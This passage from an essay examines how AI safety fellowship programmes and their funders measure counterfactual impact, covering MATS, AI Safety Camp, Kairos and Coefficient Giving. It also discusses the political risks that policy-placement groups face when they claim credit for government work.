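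Still, MATS had good reason to mention a comparison group when it answered the audit, and it pointed to its 2024 survey instead. MATS therefore probably has no comparison-group study of its own. Outsiders cannot tell whether the organizations that did not respond have private evaluations. These organizations could resolve this without publishing confidential results by stating in their annual reports who evaluated them, when, and whether the evaluator looked at what would have happened without them.

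## Is stricter evidence worth its cost, and who should hold it?

Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, doesn't think an independent analysis is "necessarily better than the default", in which a funder studies a large grantee in depth and keeps the results to itself, as Coefficient Giving did with MATS. He argues that few people can judge AI safety work well and that Coefficient employs most of the best of them. He says evaluators have to rely on near-term results such as jobs and papers, which can badly mislead someone who doesn't follow the research. His example is the dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback.

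Kidd would welcome a public evaluator for AI safety modeled on GiveWell, but he doubts that anyone could staff it. Coefficient's recruiters describe the same shortage in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. They say that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars in the field within several years, but only a "tiny number" of advisers can vet the projects. They also say that a new grantmaker would probably direct over $30 million in the first year. If they are right, those advisers have little time to study any one grantee, and other philanthropists would gain a lot from reading their findings.

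Critics reply that grantmaking and impact evaluation are different jobs. GiveWell recommends grants for oral rehydration salts and zinc, a treatment for diarrhoea, but it relies on specialists' studies to know what the treatment does. No such study of fellowships exists for Coefficient to use. Kidd's point about expertise also applies to only part of the problem. It takes knowledge of AI safety to decide which jobs are worth having, but much less to find out how many fellows would have got those jobs anyway.

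### Time, mentors and a lottery for places

One reader with experience of global health research suggested that MATS randomize a single admissions round, drawing lots among its best applicants and following both winners and losers. Kidd objected that very powerful AI is probably a few years away and that "every MATS cohort counts". Mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and they are scarcer than good applicants. MATS can't make them work with someone they didn't pick, and it might lose them if it tried. The results he cares about most, such as new organizations and senior posts, typically take 6 to 18 months to appear.

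These are good reasons not to hold a lottery. A supporter of the idea suggested announcing the draw in advance and giving the losers a certificate showing they had qualified. That would be fairer to applicants, but a mentor who wanted a particular person could still lose that person.

The objections are much weaker against a retrospective near-miss study, which changes no cohort and takes no mentor's time. The scholars of winter 2023–24 left MATS more than two years ago, so their results already exist. But a programme could run the study privately and publish it only if it liked the answer. To prevent that, it would have to publish its definitions and planned analysis before anyone opened the data.

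Kidd also asked what MATS would do with a trial's results. He wrote that a trial might show how fellowships compare with academic grants or mass publicity, but that most of those alternatives already have as much money as they can use. If so, even a disappointing result would redirect little funding. It could still change what mentors do, and Kidd describes mentors as the scarce resource. A senior researcher who learned that most of her fellows would have reached the same jobs without her might choose less obvious candidates or spend the summer on her own research.

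### What AI Safety Camp's assessment cost and earned

Kidd thinks AI Safety Camp commissioned its assessment because its fundraising had largely failed, and the history fits that view. The camp was running its ninth edition without funds and warning that it might be the last. One donor had given €5,000, five others had offered $7,000, and the camp needed another $21,000 to keep those offers. In its appeal for the money, the camp quoted Arb's preliminary estimate that each new researcher cost $12,000 to $30,000.

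The organizers later set out the arithmetic, which assumes 100 participants a year:

| Yearly budget | Cost per new researcher if 10% become researchers | If 5% do |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| $300,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |

The published range leaves out the best and worst cases. With them included, the highest figure is ten times the lowest. The estimate also combines the organizers' proposed budgets for future camps with the 5–10% from past ones. If larger camps attract less committed people, the share will fall and the cost will rise.

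Arb's measure counts every new researcher equally, which favours cheap programmes. One organizer put the camp's cost at $600 to $3,000 per participant and guessed that MATS spends about $50,000. On that guess, MATS would cost $50,000 per new researcher even if all its fellows were new to the field. That is lower than only the camp's worst case, $60,000. To justify its higher cost in the other cases, MATS would have to argue that its fellows do better research, which cost per researcher doesn't measure.

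The assessor also had some ties to the camp. Remmelt Ellen, one of the camp's organizers, said that Arb had given the work to someone with no connection to the camp, though another Arb staff member had attended early editions. He thought that connection was reason enough to take the report "with a grain of salt". In a later appeal, AI Safety Camp listed Arb among the organizations that grew out of conversations at the camp.

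Oliver Habryka, who considered the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, recommended against a grant despite the camp's good past results. He was happy with the fund's grants to earlier camps but thought the quality of project leaders had since dropped, and he was unexcited by nearly all of the people who would lead the next round. Arb was measuring what past camps had done, while Habryka was predicting what the next one would do, so both could be right. The fund's earlier grants also cast doubt on the auditor's statement that the camp never had a major funder, if the Long-Term Future Fund counts as one.

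The assessment hasn't ended the camp's money troubles. With 41 days left to raise $90,000 for the twelfth edition, the fundraising page showed no pledges (Ellen, in *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*). Pledges may have come later, and AI Safety Camp says the Survival and Flourishing Fund had offered to match donations. *Why AI Safety Camp struggles with fundraising* attributes the trouble to other causes, including Ellen's public stances and a single budget that covers both technical research and campaigns to pause AI. Its author, who admires the camp's record, worries that donors stay away because other donors have, without anyone knowing the original reason. Funders could break that pattern by publishing why they decline.

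### Kairos and its funder

Coefficient Giving gave Kairos $50 million for two years, which Kairos calls one of the funder's largest commitments to bringing people into AI safety. Kairos says that all of the about 80 people in its "shallow retrospective" had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after its programmes.

For the retrospective, an AI agent searched for the current jobs of everyone in the programmes' records, and staff checked each match by hand. This avoids the problem of alumni who don't answer surveys. But Kairos doesn't say how many people it searched for, and 80 would be much more impressive out of 400 than out of 4,000. It attributes a large fraction of the 80 mainly to its own work, partly because many had attended no other programme. That rules out some other claims to credit, but some of the 80 might have entered the field on their own.

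Kairos doesn't say that the grant depended on the retrospective, and Coefficient probably knew much more than the retrospective shows. Kairos thanks the funder's capacity-building team for "substantially shaping" its strategy, so the team had plenty of opportunity to see how the organization works. But the team would be judging its own advice if it evaluated the results. A grant of this size justifies hiring an evaluator from outside both organizations, even if she knows less about AI.

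She could probably start from data Kairos already collects. Its new database, Talent Commons, records programme participants and job applicants with their consent, and Kairos hopes it will become a way to track the impact of programmes across the field. If it included rejected applicants, it could supply the comparison group that the audit found nobody had published.

### Coefficient Giving on common standards

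Coefficient had already mentioned the project on clearer standards that it was considering in August 2026 fourteen months earlier, when it was still called Open Philanthropy. After a grant round for groups that raise money for charity, Basnak (2025) reported in *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Giving RFP* that methods for estimating counterfactual impact varied widely, and mentioned the same possible project.

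Both posts come from the team that funds effective giving and careers, while a different team funded Kairos. So even if the project goes ahead, its standards may not reach the largest AI safety grants. The careers team does have a working measure. According to Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026), it judged many career-advising applications by how many people they would move into high-impact work per dollar. But it published only a portfolio average, about $5,500 of social benefit per dollar, and called its estimates early and uncertain. Outsiders can't check that average without the estimates for individual grants.

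Basnak's forecast is easier to test. She expected $1.57 million in grants to raise more than $6 million, after adjustments, within one to two years. Coefficient could publish the actual total in 2027. Publishing a similar forecast for each AI safety grant would let readers check how good Coefficient's private judgement is.

Coefficient has also shown that a funder can pay for evaluation. One of its 2026 grants supports an effort to measure the long-term effects of the ODI Fellowship, which places young economists in the governments of poorer countries. Talos and Horizon run similar programs in Brussels and Washington, so they may be able to use the ODI study's method.

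One funder of AI safety projects wished Coefficient would publish its analyses of grants above $10 million, which it has presumably already written. Future applicants might then learn what Coefficient rewards and write their proposals to match. Coefficient could reduce that risk by waiting until a grant had ended, though by then the analysis would be less useful to other donors.

### The political price of credit

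The case for keeping evidence private is stronger for policy work. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that in October 2023 Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND, told an internal meeting that its analyses had informed new export controls and President Biden's executive order on AI, which was expected the following week. Whether or not RAND had promised the White House discretion, claiming credit for an order the president had not yet signed could make officials warier of future advisers.

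Senator Ted Cruz later used RAND's role against it. In a letter available from the Senate Commerce Committee, he wrote that Matheny had "openly admitted" that RAND helped draft the order, and that the order contained all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made to Congress. Think tanks also cite matching texts when they claim credit, and the argument is no stronger when an opponent makes it. A RAND spokesperson had described a smaller role, limited to initial recommendations on some provisions. Cruz also asked RAND to list meetings and identify all its staff who had worked with the federal government, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024).

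Placements carry the same risk. The Washington Examiner quoted Horizon's own profiles of two fellows who had worked on export controls, and noted that both were offered jobs that would keep them in government. A funder would read those offers as evidence that the fellowship worked, but the newspaper presented them as a sign of an outside group's lasting influence. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that host offices direct the fellows' work. That is a sensible defence, but an organization that relies on it can't also claim credit for the policies its fellows worked on.

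Lawmakers may not want to share credit either, since they want voters to see a bill as their own work. Senator Jim Banks hosted a Horizon fellow before he introduced the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office didn't answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape it. The press office may just have been busy, and some legislators are happy to name their helpers, as Scott Wiener's office did when it publicly listed the three sponsors of SB 53.

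Staying quiet doesn't protect an organization from suspicion. Fortune (2023), summarizing a Politico investigation, said that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence by paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Publicity can go well. TechCongress, another non-profit, has placed 140 technologists in congressional offices, and Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) covered it warmly, including one fellow's help with an antitrust report. The coverage probably differed because of the funders' reputations, since Horizon and TechCongress do much the same thing.

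That reputation has become a bigger liability. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile investigation, treats Encode's publicly disclosed donors and its acknowledged help with an open letter as evidence of a coordinated campaign. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* is more careful and notes that officials' ties to a think tank don't show that its donors dictated their views.

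A funder could partly avoid the problem by hiring someone to interview officials in confidence about all its policy grantees at once. The interviewer could then publish how many claims she checked and how many the officials confirmed, without naming a bill or an office. Donors would learn a lot about how far to trust such reports from a result like "officials confirmed nine of twenty claims", and a hostile senator would find very little in it to quote.
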